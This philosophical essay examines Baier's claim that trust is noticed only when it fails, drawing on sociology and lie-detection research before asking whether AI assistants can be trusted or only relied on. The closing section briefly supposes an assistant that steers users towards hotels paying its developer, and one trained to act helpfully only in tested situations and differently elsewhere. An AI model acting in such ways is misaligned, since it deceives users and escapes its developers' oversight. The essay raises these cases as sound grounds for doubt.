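Baier's idea can be adapted to test whether the sleeping passenger's dependence was trust at all. Suppose another traveller wakes her before anything has happened and asks why she isn't worried about her bag. If she says that most people wouldn't steal from someone who is asleep, she was relying on at least minimal good will. If she points to a camera above the door, she was relying on her neighbour's fear of getting caught. Kant's neighbours, asked a similar question, would have mentioned his habits. The test is imperfect, because the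 question may itself make her uneasy, just as a question about the silver would make the host uneasy. She might also invent an answer, and an infant could not answer at all. But the test distinguishes cases that look identical from outside, without requiring her to have made a decision.

### The passenger wakes up

Suppose the man takes the bag and gets off while the passenger sleeps. When she finds out, she feels betrayed, or at least let down. This supports the view that she had been trusting him, because she would hardly react this way if she had relied on him only as she relies on the train's brakes.

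However, her reaction is weaker evidence than it seems. She would also be angry if he had snatched the bag while she was awake and clutching it, even though she would not have been trusting him with it. People resent theft whether or not they trusted the thief. A more specific complaint, that he did it while she was asleep beside him, is better evidence. She could make that complaint only if she thought her being asleep should have mattered to him. Coliva can make little use of this evidence, because she denies that trust has any essential connection with feeling betrayed.

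Luhmann would point out that the passenger had not decided anything; she got tired and fell asleep. If a friend calls her foolish for trusting a stranger, she can reply that she never weighed the matter, so there was no choice to criticise. This favours the view that she had only confidence. Yet people can assess attitudes that nobody decided to adopt. The friend cannot accuse her of having made a bad bet, but he might reasonably tell her that she is too careless on trains, just as he might say that she is too quick to believe what she reads.

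On balance, the passenger's case and that of the shopper who gets too little change support Baier and the first group of critics, who hold that a person can trust without having thought of the alternative. But the passenger's case does not support the stronger claim that people trust whatever they depend on without thinking. She also depended, without thinking about it, on the brakes, the signalling and the sobriety of a driver she never saw. She may have trusted the driver, but Lagerspetz and Hertzberg are right to ask what we mean by saying so.

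The two sides also disagree about what the passenger learns from the theft. If she had been trusting the man all along, she discovers that she had been counting on his decency. For Coliva, she notices something that had been in the background. Lagerspetz would be wary of calling this the discovery of a hidden fact about her mind. In his view, when she says that she had trusted the man, she is looking back on the journey in a new way and accusing him of a wrong.

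On Hardin's account, a failure of trust shows the truster that she misjudged somebody's interests. The passenger had made no such judgement, so she learns only that there was something she should perhaps have thought about. On Luhmann's account, she discovers that she could have stayed awake or kept the bag under her arm, but again she discovers no past trust. The next time she takes the train she will know that she has a choice, and only then will she be able to trust the person beside her.

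If Luhmann is right, Baier's comparison with air fits confidence, which people overlook until it fails them, but not trust, because nobody can begin to trust without noticing that they have something to lose.

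## Whether trust is noticed only when it fails

The sleeping passenger first thought about her dependence on the man beside her when her bag was gone, whether or not she had trusted him. Baier's remark about air is a general claim about such cases. Taken literally, it means that people notice trust only when something has gone wrong with it. Anyone who uses this claim as a guide must also assume that people notice when trust fails and that their conclusions are then accurate. Baier asserts only the literal claim, and much of her own work counts against the two assumptions. The claim and the two assumptions can each be tested separately, partly against evidence from sociology and psychology.

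### People who notice trust while it works

Baier's milder claim is only about when "most of us" notice trust "most easily", so it leaves room for other ways of noticing it. She gives an example on page 237. Before going into a dark street or the library stacks, she looks quickly around, judges the few people there to be "nondangerous", and goes ahead. She knows that she is leaving her safety and her pocketbook within their reach, although none of them has done anything wrong. She also uses the stacks as an example of trust that people hardly notice, so the same person may notice her trust there on a dark evening but not on a busy afternoon.

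Newcomers notice trust by comparison, as Baier's example of moving to a tense neighbourhood shows, and they can notice more trust as well as less. A woman who has always lived where people lock up their bicycles will notice at once if she moves to a village where nobody does. She notices the villagers' trust because there is so much of it, so her case is a counterexample to the claim that we notice trust only when it is scarce or polluted.

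The remark also leaves out the people who are trusted. In the 1991 lectures, Baier asks what principles there could be for those who "find themselves trusted although they never invited the trust" (p. 123). They have given no assurance except by continuing to behave as expected and never saying "Don't trust me!" Such a person may be well aware of a neighbour's trust because it is intact and she doesn't want it. Pedro, the boy with the 50-peso note in Hertzberg's example, also felt the principal's trust before he lost the money.

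People with little power often have to notice both their own trust and the trust that people above them place in them. Baier adds "judicious untrustworthiness" to the watchful distrust of women, workers and former slaves (1986, p. 253). Someone who means to choose when to let another person down has to know what that person is counting on. Baier mentions that slaves continued to cook for their owners (p. 252). Even if an owner could eat his dinner without thinking about this trust, the cook could hardly have been unaware that his life depended on her.

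A defender of the remark could answer that watchful people have learned from earlier failures, their own or other people's. The woman who looks around before entering the stacks has probably heard of attacks in such places. This is plausible for her, but it does not explain the newcomer to the village or the neighbour who did not want to be trusted. All of these people can see how things might be otherwise, and a move, a warning or a responsibility can make that alternative vivid, just as a failure does.

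Research on lying often starts from a similar idea. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, suggest that people accept most statements at face value, and come to think of one as truthful only after considering that it might be deceptive. On this view, a listener can notice honesty even if nobody has lied to her.

### Garfinkel's experiments

In the 1960s the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel tried to make unspoken expectations visible by having his students violate them. What he called "trust" does not require relying on another person's good will, as Baier's does. Watson (2009) explains in *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel's Notion of Trust* that, for Garfinkel, people who do something together must trust one another to be engaged in the same activity, to be competent at it, and to assume the same in return. Two chess players who detest each other can still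 trust each other in this sense.

In one experiment in Garfinkel (1963), *A Conception of, and Experiments with, "Trust"*, students played noughts and crosses with people who did not know about the experiment. After the other player's first move, the student rubbed out the mark, put it in a different square and then made their own move as though nothing unusual had happened. More than three-quarters of the other players objected or asked for an explanation. In other experiments, students tried to bargain in shops with fixed prices, or asked a friend who mentioned a flat tyre what he meant by a flat tyre.

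Watson explains why such breaches bewilder people as well as annoy them. A man who hits the ball hard at a woman on the other side in a mixed doubles match at a tennis club may be breaking a rule of polite play, but everyone still knows they are playing tennis, and the umpire will not rule against the shot. If somebody moves his opponent's mark in noughts and crosses, however, she is left unsure what they are playing, or whether they are playing at all.

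In Garfinkel's most famous experiment, students acted like boarders in their own homes. According to Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*, he asked them to do this for between 15 minutes and an hour, being polite, avoiding getting personal, using formal address and speaking only when spoken to. In nine of the 49 cases, the student refused or could not carry it through. Most of the other families were astonished. They asked whether the student was ill or had lost a job, and some accused the student of being selfish or rude. Garfinkel (1967), in *Studies of the Routine Grounds of Everyday Activities*, reports that few relatives found the experiment instructive even after hearing the explanation. One student's sister said coldly, "We're not rats, you know," and asked for no more experiments.

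No family had ever made a rule against a daughter asking her mother's permission to take a snack from the refrigerator. The relatives' anger shows how much they had expected without saying so. But they looked for the cause in the student's health, job or temper, not in their own expectations. They noticed within minutes that something was wrong, yet most of them do not seem to have learned what they had taken for granted.

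The experiments also can't show that a breach is the only way to notice an expectation. Garfinkel had to know about the expectations before he could design breaches of them, and the students who refused the task presumably foresaw how their families would react. In an earlier exercise, he had told students to look at their homes as a boarder would, without acting any differently. They were surprised at how familiarly their relatives treated one another. Many became uncomfortably aware of small habits, such as how they handled the cutlery, and some found the exercise hard to keep up because it made the family's bickering so noticeable. The students noticed these things by taking an outsider's point of view, without anyone breaking a rule.

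Another of Garfinkel's exercises comes closer to trust in Baier's sense. He told students to talk to someone while assuming that the other person had hidden motives and was trying to mislead them. Only two of 35 students tried this with a stranger, because most were afraid it would get out of hand. They found the assumption hard to keep up even with friends and relatives. One student said that distrusting the other person took so much effort that she couldn't follow the conversation, and that she couldn't imagine anyone deceiving her about such trivial matters.

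This supports part of Baier's picture. When the students tried to stop trusting their friends, they discovered that trusting them ordinarily took no effort. But they discovered this by experimenting with their own attitude, while their friends remained trustworthy. When one student kept asking a bus driver whether he would pass her street, he shouted at her that he had already told her once. He noticed her distrust immediately, although a minute earlier he had probably not thought about whether his passengers trusted him.

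### How people find out about lies

Families notice a polite daughter because she doesn't try to hide what she is doing, whereas people who abuse trust usually do. Psychologists have studied lies more than any other breach of trust, and their research gives a rough idea of how often people notice breaches. It is only rough because many lies don't betray anyone, and people often betray trust without lying.

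Bond and DePaulo combined the results of 206 reports, in which 24,483 people judged whether statements by 4,435 speakers were lies. In a typical study, 41 people without special training or equipment judged 16 short statements by different speakers, and half of the statements were lies. On average, people judged 54% of the statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Although they were looking for lies, they recognised only 47% of them, compared with 61% of the true statements.

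Groups that were better at catching lies tended to be worse at recognising the truth. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were, not in how well they could tell lies from truths. Levine and his colleagues found the same pattern when they made people suspicious on purpose. Suspicious listeners catch more lies but also disbelieve more honest people, and the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

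These results might understate how well people notice deception. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the speakers and judges knew each other. The typical statement lasted under a minute, and the judges could not ask anyone else about it or wait to see what happened. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, point out that such experiments give judges little evidence except the speaker's behaviour, which is a poor sign of lying.

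In 2002, Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked college students to remember a lie they had detected and to say how they had found out. Most had learned the truth hours, weeks or months later, from other people, physical evidence, something they already knew, or a confession. The liars were mostly friends, partners and relatives. Sánchez and colleagues report that across four such studies, 82% of the clues people mentioned came from information of this kind and 17% from the liar's behaviour, though a later study did not find the same difference.

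Experiments confirm that knowing a speaker's circumstances helps people judge whether the speaker is lying. In eight experiments, people who had only the speaker's behaviour to go on were right 57% of the time, while those who also knew something about the circumstances were right 75% of the time. In another experiment, people who could only watch the speakers were right 51% of the time, and those who also knew whether each speaker had an incentive to lie were right 76% of the time. People who knew the incentives but could not watch were right 97% of the time, because watching the speakers distracted the others from better evidence.

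Memories of detected lies probably favour the dramatic ones, so Sánchez and colleagues had 25 students in Spain fill in an online form whenever they thought they had caught someone lying to them in person. Over ten weeks, the students reported 67 lies. They had discovered 61% of these without first suspecting anything, usually through evidence or other outside information. In an example invented by Sánchez and colleagues, Lucy tells her boyfriend John that she has to study all weekend, and he has no reason to doubt her until he sees a photograph of her dancing with another man on Saturday night.

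If John had not seen the photograph, he would have gone on believing her and would have had nothing to report. The diaries and the students' recollections cannot include lies that went undetected. Another diary study gives some idea of how many there may be. In 1996 DePaulo and her colleagues found that American college students told about two lies a day. If the students in Spain were hearing lies at a similar rate, each would have heard more than a hundred in ten weeks, but on average they detected fewer than three each. The comparison is crude because the two studies differ in country, period and method, and most everyday lies are too small for anyone to look into. Even so, the difference is so large that it is hard to believe people usually notice when someone deceives them.

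### Why people don't suspect

The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains these findings with truth-default theory. According to the theory, people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. This usually serves them well, because most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, but it also leaves them open to deception. People become suspicious when they see that a speaker has a motive to lie, when she behaves as they think liars behave, when what she says does not fit what they know, or when someone else warns them. If the suspicion is strong enough, they investigate.

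The theory fits Baier's description of unnoticed trust well, and it also explains why a breach is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to notice trust. Customers may think about whether they trust an honest salesman because his commission gives him a motive to lie, yet never think about whether they trust a liar who has no obvious motive.

Levine writes on his website that researchers have now tested and replicated all the theory's major claims. Others accept much of the evidence but explain it differently. According to Chris Street's rival account, which Sánchez and colleagues also describe, people who believe a stranger are making their best guess. They know that people are generally honest, and they rely on this when they have no better information about the particular statement. On Levine's account the listener has not thought about the matter, while on Street's she has used what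 she knows about people in general, so the disagreement resembles the one between Coliva and Hardin. The diary study was not designed to decide between Levine's and Street's accounts, and its results fit both.

### When people have reason not to see

Vrij (2004) found no real support for the idea that people detect lies more easily in friends or lovers than in strangers. As two people become closer, they grow more confident that they can tell when the other is lying, but also more inclined to believe each other. So people may be less likely to look for a failure of trust in a close relationship, even though they are more confident that they would notice one.

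The psychologist Jennifer Freyd went further in her theory of betrayal trauma, developed in the 1990s. She argued that people who depend on someone may fail to see that person's betrayal because seeing it would endanger them. Ordinarily a person who discovers a betrayal confronts the offender or leaves. A child whose parent abuses her can't safely do either, because she needs the parent to feed and protect her. Freyd thought that not knowing, or forgetting, could help such a child stay attached to the parent. She later applied "betrayal blindness" to adults as well, such as a wife who overlooks the signs of an affair or an employee who ignores mistreatment at work.

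Freyd supported the theory with surveys in which people whose abuser had been a caregiver were more likely to report gaps in their memory of the abuse. In 2007 the psychologist Richard McNally doubted that this evidence showed amnesia, since a person who has not thought about something for years may have been able to remember it all along. A young child may also not understand at the time what an abuser is doing, and so may have no betrayal to forget. Surveys that rely on people's memories of their own forgetting are poor evidence for deciding between these explanations.

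McNally's objections are strongest against the claim that dependence causes people to lose memories. Even without that claim, there is reason to doubt that people notice when trust fails. People who have a great deal to lose by discovering a betrayal have a motive not to ask questions. The wife in Baier's lectures, for example, refuses to listen to unwelcome news. Since people mostly discover lies through evidence and other people, someone who avoids both can remain ignorant for a long time even if their memory is normal.

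But dependence does not always have this effect. The people Baier describes as watchful also depended on others who could exploit them, and on Freyd's account we would expect some of them to look away. Both accounts can be right, because watchfulness is useful to someone who can act on what she sees. The cook who knows that her owner is cruel can hide food or plan an escape, but a four-year-old doesn't have those options.

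### What people conclude from a betrayal

Someone who discovers a betrayal has learned that one person let her down on one occasion. She may also draw conclusions about that person, people like him, and how to avoid another betrayal, but any of these could be wrong.

First, she may be wrong about the betrayal itself. The students in Spain were very sure of the lies they reported, rating their confidence at 4.5 out of 5 on average, but nobody checked whether they were right. Bond and DePaulo found that in laboratory studies where half the statements were lies, people who judged a statement to be a lie were right about 56% of the time.

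Such a judgement would be much less reliable where lies are rarer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, and that people do exactly as well as in the laboratory. They would detect 47 of the lies but also disbelieve 351 (39%) of the 900 true statements, so only about 12% of their accusations would be correct. This is not an estimate of how often real accusations are wrong, because people are less suspicious in ordinary life and make fewer accusations. But it shows why results from an even mix of lies and truths can't simply be applied to everyday life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) takes up this problem in reanalysing Bond and DePaulo's data.

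The errors also affect some people more than others. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) combined the results of many studies and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. An honest person who seems muddled may therefore be suspected while a fluent liar is not.

People who have detected lies do not seem to learn from the experience how lies are found out. In 2015, Jaume Masip and Carmen Herrero asked people how lies can be detected, and most of the answers were about the liar's behaviour. They then asked the same people how they had detected a lie in the past, and most of the answers were about evidence and other outside information.

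Baier was more concerned about how far distrust spreads. In the 1991 lectures she calls a "life-poisoning reaction to any betrayal of trust" the worst pathology of trust (p. 129). She says a bad enough betrayal can leave a victim with a "lasting inability" to enjoy the kind of good the victim had entrusted to someone. Her examples are date rape and incest, which may destroy a victim's capacity for intimacy with people who have done her no harm. Baier thinks few fates are worse than distrusting everyone around you.

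Baier did not think that the victim of a betrayal should distrust only the offender. On page 124 she asks how many rapes a woman should suffer "before turning against all men", and how the men she knows should react if they all come under "unfair" suspicion. Baier herself puts "unfair" in quotation marks, and she gives no answer. On page 135 she quotes Francis Bacon's line "He that injures one threatens a hundred", which suggests that other people may have reason to be wary too. But she doubts that we know "how to group people in trust-relevant ways". Suppose a shopper finds poison in one jar and cannot tell from the jar alone where it was poisoned. If someone tampered with it at the factory, the shopper should avoid that brand in every shop. If another customer did it in the aisle, the shopper has more reason to avoid other brands on the same shelf.

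Experiments suggest that people often group others by irrelevant features. Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulus Generalization as a Mechanism for Learning to Trust*, had people play an investment game with three partners, one of whom usually kept the money instead of sharing it. The participants then chose partners for a second game from photographs of strangers, not knowing that the researchers had blended these faces with those of the earlier partners. The more a stranger looked like the partner who had cheated them, the more they avoided that stranger. They were not aware of using this resemblance, which is no evidence that a stranger will cheat.

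The distrust in this experiment spread beyond the offender but not to everyone, and it faded as the faces became less similar to the offender's. The experiment involved small losses in a game, so we can learn little from it about how people react to rape or to a parent's abuse, the cases in which Baier most feared a lasting general distrust.

Some people can keep their distrust narrow even after a serious offence. The morning after the Irish farmer attacked her, the student in Baier's story walked to the farm by the road, paid his wife the rent and the milk bill, and said goodbye to them both. Baier thinks the wife, who had taught the student to bake bread, was owed a normal farewell whatever her husband had done. She calls the student "tough" and says not everyone can recover as the student did. She also considers it lucky that the harm was not worse, so the story is not a recommendation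 to treat every attacker's household this way.

Once distrust has spread too far, ordinary experience may not correct it. In *Why So Cynical?*, Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning (2010) showed people short videos of others and asked whether they would trust each of them with money. The participants greatly underestimated how many would have repaid their trust. Those who then learned how everyone in the videos had behaved became less cynical. Others learned only about the people they had chosen to trust, as happens in life, so they found out when they had trusted a cheat but not when they had turned away someone honest. They stayed about as cynical as participants who learned nothing.

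So a betrayal can teach someone an important fact about the person who betrayed her and still leave her with false beliefs about everyone else. This is a reason for caution about Baier's statement that we come to understand trust "posthumously". The victim may know better what she had at stake, as the shoppers did after the poisoning, without knowing any better whom to trust.

Of the three claims, only the one Baier made holds up, and only in her milder wording. Most people seem to give little thought to trust that is working, and they notice it most easily when something goes wrong. But some notice it without any failure, many failures go unnoticed, and those who discover one often draw the wrong lesson. The stronger claim, that people notice trust only when it fails, may seem convincing because people who check it against memory can recall only the failures they found out about.

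## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

Baier's remark about air concerns trust in people, but many people now also depend on artificial intelligence without much thought. Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant on her phone manage her calendar, and she misses a hospital appointment because the assistant moved it to make room for a work meeting. Until then she had not considered how much she was leaving to it. If she had been trusting the assistant, she is in the position of Baier's shoppers after the poisoning, and Baier's remark applies to her. If she had only been relying on it, she is more like Kant's neighbours on a morning when he overslept, and at most a similar remark about reliance applies.

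### The case for reliance only

In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. The paper begins with two people who rely on somebody, but only the second trusts the person he relies on. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine and come home at seven every Monday for a month, and his plan depends on her doing it again. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, goes to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she will find some way to help.

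Hatherley thinks an AI system lacks the right kind of motive and the responsibility that Brendan's doctor has. For Baier the right motive would be good will, and for Russell Hardin it would be taking someone's interests into account because they are that person's interests. Hardin wrote that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. As for responsibility, a doctor who accepts a patient's trust has a duty to try to do what the patient is counting on, and the patient can blame her if she doesn't. If an AI system misses a disease and the patient dies, people blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley compares trusting such a system to trusting the sun to rise.

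According to Hatherley, this matters little while AI is a tool like a stethoscope, because the patient trusts the doctor who interprets the results. But if AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will depend on something they cannot trust. Hatherley fears that relationships between patients and doctors will become shallower. This conclusion is less well supported than the rest, because a doctor may defer to a better diagnostician out of concern for her patient, just as she sends his blood to a laboratory instead of guessing. The patient can still trust her to know when to defer and to notice when a result makes no sense.

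The philosopher Mark Ryan reached a similar conclusion the same year in *In AI We Trust* (2020), a response to an expert group appointed by the European Commission. In its 2019 guidelines for "trustworthy AI", the group asked people to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. On Ryan's definition, someone who trusts another person is confident that he will do something, believes he is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if he doesn't. She also thinks he is acting from good will or from a commitment to their relationship, and she may feel betrayed if he fails her.

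A passenger in a self-driving car can meet the first three conditions. Ryan argues that she cannot meet the others, because the car has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. Some writers define trust as only a calculation that somebody will perform as expected. AI satisfies that definition, but Ryan replies that it describes only reliance. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to think of it as human and draws attention away from the companies that should answer for it.

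The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh suggested that people may have a "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to them as social beings, whatever the machines are really like. Ryan answers that this would be misplaced trust, but misplaced trust is still trust. A man who confides in a swindler trusts him, even though the swindler has no good will toward him. Similarly, on Baier's account, the woman with the calendar trusts her assistant if she believes it is on her side, even if she is wrong and has never put the belief into words.

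The arguments about motive and responsibility support the conclusion that AI systems do not deserve trust, but they do not show that nobody trusts them. Baier's remark about air describes what people overlook in their own attitudes, and people could overlook their trust in AI even if no AI system deserved it.

### Trust in the people behind the system

Perhaps the woman was trusting the company that made the assistant. Baier's definition allows this, since she lets the trusted party be an artificial person, such as a firm or a nation (1986, p. 240). The proposal is attractive because the people in a company may or may not care about its customers, they make commitments, and customers can blame them. It also answers Ryan's worry about responsibility.

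In *Trust in Technological Systems*, the philosopher of technology Philip Nickel (2011) finds this proposal incomplete. On the proposal, someone who trusts a bridge not to crumble is really trusting the people who built and maintain it, and a driver who trusts his Honda to start is really trusting the Honda Motor Company and its employees. But Nickel argues that when the driver turns the key, he relies on the ignition to fire, and the employees don't make it fire. We can trust something to do only what we could rely on it to do, so if the driver trusts anything to start the engine, he trusts the car.

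A defender of the proposal can reply that the driver relies on the employees for something else, which is to have built the car properly. On this view, he trusts them to have done that but merely relies on the car. Nickel's argument shows that the driver depends on both the company and the car, but not that he trusts the car.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives a further reason for separating trust in an object from trust in its makers. Nguyen points out that a climber with an old rope has to decide whether to trust that particular rope after years of wear, and the manufacturer's intentions don't settle the question. Nguyen adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work inside. So even an honest and competent company may be unable to predict what its assistant will do with a particular calendar. A customer can still trust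 the company to test carefully and to admit and correct the assistant's faults.

Most users could not name the people they would be trusting. Nguyen describes Google Search as an assembly of parts from thousands of researchers and institutions, many of which use parts from elsewhere and keep changing them. On Baier's account, users could still trust these people, because a climate of trust doesn't require knowing their names. A plane passenger has never met the mechanics, but she expects people in that job to do it properly. A user may expect the same of software engineers. But this expectation is so vague that Lagerspetz and Hertzberg's complaint about the readers in the library would apply to it too.

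Some people who depend on AI have not chosen to. Nickel discusses an electronic voting system in the United Arab Emirates, where the rulers' courts appointed an electoral college of several thousand citizens. A 2007 paper describes the absence of requests for a recount as perhaps the clearest sign of voters' trust, but does not address what the citizens without a vote thought. Nickel replies that putting up with a system is different from trusting it, and that people trust a system only if they would be willing to use it given a real choice. By this standard, applying for a job does not in itself show that an applicant trusts the AI system that screens her application. She is like Baier's customers, who went on buying food after the poisonings because they had to eat.

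### Trust in the system itself

Nickel thinks that people can trust a machine directly, without attributing good will to it. On his account, someone trusts a machine if she thinks its performance likely enough to be worth relying on, and also feels entitled to that performance. He bases the second condition on how people react when machines fail. A failed prediction should leave a person puzzled, but people get angry when the car fails to start or their thesis will not print. The unlikelihood of the failure does not explain their anger. A gambler who bets on heads has no cause to be annoyed with a coin that lands tails, but he has some cause to be annoyed with a coin that a vending machine refuses to recognise, because the coin is supposed to work.

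"Supposed to" does not express a moral demand here. Nickel draws a comparison with a baker who leaves dough to rise overnight and counts on herself to remember it the next day. If she forgets, she will be frustrated with her memory, even though it had no obligation to her. In later work on medical AI, he moved closer to Baier, proposing that people trust a system when they give it discretion over something they value and expect it to serve its purpose. But if the system fails, any blame goes to its designers.

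Nickel identifies an attitude that a simple contrast between trust and reliance leaves out, because feeling entitled to a machine's performance is more than predicting it. But Baier meant more than this by trust. A person can feel entitled to a vending machine's performance while knowing that it has no concern for her.

Nguyen departs further from Baier. For him, trusting something to do a job means having an attitude of not questioning that it will. A climber who trusts her rope is disposed both to accept at once that it will hold and to turn away doubts about it. She can still respond to a serious reason for doubt, such as a visible cut. But she does not reconsider the rope at every move, just as someone who has decided where to eat dinner does not reconsider at every street corner.

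Trust in Nguyen's sense differs from both reliance and belief. A beginner halfway up a climbing wall relies on the rope to save his life, and he may also know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use. But he does not yet trust the rope in Nguyen's sense, because he keeps testing it and telling himself that it is safe. The climbing teacher Arno Ilgner has beginners climb a little above their last anchor point and jump off repeatedly until they are bored, then do the same from slightly higher. Through this practice, they learn to stop thinking about a rope they already had good reasons to rely on.

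Nguyen treats his online calendar in the same way. When it shows a meeting at noon, he goes, and when it shows nothing, he assumes he is free. In *How much should we trust technology?*, a 2021 New Statesman essay, he says he trusts his phone's calendar more than his own memory. He thinks people have to take this attitude to many things because "the price of eternal vigilance is mental exhaustion".

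Baier and many later philosophers take the possibility of betrayal as a sign of trust, and a rope or a calendar seems unable to betray anyone. Nguyen replies that people do speak of being betrayed by their shaking hands or failing memory, and quotes the writer Betty Berzon, who said after an earthquake that being betrayed by the ground felt like "the ultimate treachery". Hands have no good will and have made no promises, but they are supposed to work together with the rest of the person. When people stop questioning a tool, it comes to work almost like another part of them. Someone whose bookshelf collapses is annoyed, but she reacts more sharply if her computer mouse starts moving by itself, because she had been using it without thinking, much as she uses her hand.

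This explains why the failure of a familiar tool can be so disturbing. It is less clear that the feeling is betrayal. Nguyen calls it alienation, which he considers either a type of betrayal or something close to it. Someone betrayed by a friend can ask him for an explanation or an apology, but it makes no sense to ask a mouse for either. Nguyen does not claim that objects deserve moral criticism, and he presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the kind Baier described. Unlike Coliva, he can therefore accept that Baier's distinction is real.

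### Nguyen's use of the air comparison

Nguyen came to his view partly through a car accident, in which another driver lost control on a narrow mountain highway and hit his car head-on. Afterwards he could no longer drive without worrying whether each approaching car would swerve into him. He says he would have given the same estimate of the average driver's good will before and after the accident, and he still relied on other drivers just as much. He realised how much he had been trusting them only when he could no longer stop questioning whether they would hit him.

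He cites Baier as comparing trust to air and saying that "we only notice it when it has departed". In the New Statesman essay he extends the comparison to machines. Before the accident, he writes, he had also been trusting brakes, belts, power-steering cables and traffic lights a thousand times a day without ever noticing.

This paraphrase keeps Baier's comparison to scarce air but drops the one to polluted air, although pollution is the greater danger in his own account of technology. The essay points out that Google constantly adjusts how its search engine works, so someone who lets the engine direct her attention has handed part of her thinking to a process that someone else can change. She still trusts the engine and may not notice any change.

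The comparison with air fits the unquestioning attitude so well that it may be true by definition. If trusting a rope means not asking whether it will hold, a climber cannot trust the rope while she is asking. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate thesis that adapts Nguyen's account to AI, remarks that the comparison doesn't always work, since a climber notices that he is trusting his belayer, the person who holds the other end of the rope. Nguyen might say that such a climber is still learning to trust, but his account also allows a better answer. He imagines a researcher who studies memory failure and knows her own memory is fallible, yet never doubts what she remembers having for breakfast. Similarly, a climber can be aware that she trusts her belayer without asking whether he will catch her. Even on Nguyen's account, then, people can notice trust that is intact.

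### Whether the word should cover machines

Baier and Nguyen each describe something real, so the dispute is partly about which of the two the word "trust" should refer to. Hatherley prefers to speak of reliable AI and keep "trust" for relationships between beings with agency. This usage would make people less likely to expect good will from a machine or to excuse the company that sold it.

Some philosophers answer that if only agents can be trusted, then only agents can be distrusted, and people who suspect an AI system can only decline to rely on it. But people often can't avoid relying on a system, and they then need a way to describe relying on it with suspicion. Nguyen's account provides one. He trusts the pavement, distrusts icy ground, and has neither attitude towards an ordinary hiking path, which he walks along without worrying until he comes to a bumpy patch. A person crossing ice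 relies on it while questioning every step, and a patient might have to rely on a hospital's AI system in the same way. The same philosophers add that suspicion and even resentment may be useful where large companies control a technology and have different aims from its users.

Refusing to rely on something is not the same as distrusting it, but someone who keeps to Baier's definition can still say that the patient relies on the system warily and distrusts the company behind it. This may even be better, because resentment of a company can lead to a complaint or a lawsuit. If talk of trusting machines hides who is responsible, talk of distrusting them may do so too. A customer who is angry with a chatbot, for example, may not think to blame the bank that replaced its staff with one. The argument that people can distrust the system itself is more persuasive when it behaves badly and nobody,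 including its developer, knows why. The patient may then have no particular complaint against the company but still have good reason to watch the system closely.

Another option is to leave the definition open. *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, an article on medical AI, classifies how trust and distrust can go wrong, partly because philosophers disagree so much about what trust in AI would be. It also mentions the worry about "ethics washing", in which organisations use ethical language to make their products look better than they are. Doctors can agree that a colleague was wrong to accept an AI system's diagnosis without agreeing whether she trusted the system or relied on it. But the distinction affects what they should expect her to have learned. She was mistaken about the system's accuracy in either case, but if she trusted it in Baier's sense, she was also mistaken about whether it had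 any concern for the patient.

### Assistants that converse and use discretion

Hatherley was writing about systems that diagnose disease. Ryan, writing in 2020, limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, partly because he considered more general systems speculative. An assistant that answers letters, plans journeys and gives advice on a divorce is not narrow. Its range matters little to Ryan's argument, which depends on emotion and responsibility. It matters more that such assistants hold conversations and have discretion, and that their developers train them towards stated values.

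Conversation mainly affects what users believe about an AI assistant. When a user mentions an illness, the assistant may reply with words that would express concern if a friend said them. Those words are poor evidence of good will, because developers train assistants to reply this way, and a con artist can say them too. But they make it easier for the user to assume, without thinking about it, that the assistant wishes her well. If she does assume this, then on Baier's account she trusts the assistant, whereas she would only rely on a spreadsheet.

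Discretion matters because Baier's remark about machines seems to depend on it. On page 117 of the 1991 lectures, she contrasts a trustworthy person with a well-programmed robot. The robot dependably follows its program, but people want someone they trust to use judgement when something unexpected happens.

Unlike that robot, an assistant told to "sort out my week" has to choose between a work meeting and a hospital appointment, perhaps without any instruction that covers the choice. Baier's three-place form fits the case well, with the woman as A, the assistant as B, and her time and health as C. The assistant may also go beyond what she left to it, as the babysitter did by painting the nursery purple. And she faces the danger that Baier thought special to trusting. If the assistant tended to recommend hotels that pay its developer, each recommendation would look reasonable, and she might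 never discover the pattern.

Users can limit this discretion to certain contexts. Kearns used to lend his car to a friend who had just got his licence. After the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco, Kearns still let him take the car out alone in the suburbs, but not in the city. A user might let an assistant arrange her lunches without asking, but not her medical appointments. She will probably draw that line only after something has gone wrong, unless she has thought beforehand about what she is handing over.

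An AI system's discretion weakens Baier's contrast with the robot, but it doesn't give the system good will. Some developers publish descriptions of the values they aim to train into their assistants, often including care for the user. Hardin's automaton was also programmed to serve his interests, but he refused to call his attitude to it trust. One possible reason is that its concern would come from its makers. That can't be sufficient, since people also get much of their concern for others from an upbringing they did not choose.

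A better reason for doubt is that training may produce helpful behaviour without concern for the user. An assistant could learn to act helpfully in the situations its developers test, but act quite differently in one they did not foresee. The user would then be in much the same position as the husband in Baier's example who thinks that only fear keeps his wife to her duties, though the user usually knows even less about the assistant than the husband knows about his wife.

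A developer that publishes values for its assistant also makes a commitment. If the assistant ignores those values, the user has a complaint against the developer, which chose to publish them. On Hawley's account, trust is reliance on someone to meet a commitment, so the developer is the natural object of trust. The assistant would be an object of trust only if it could make commitments of its own.

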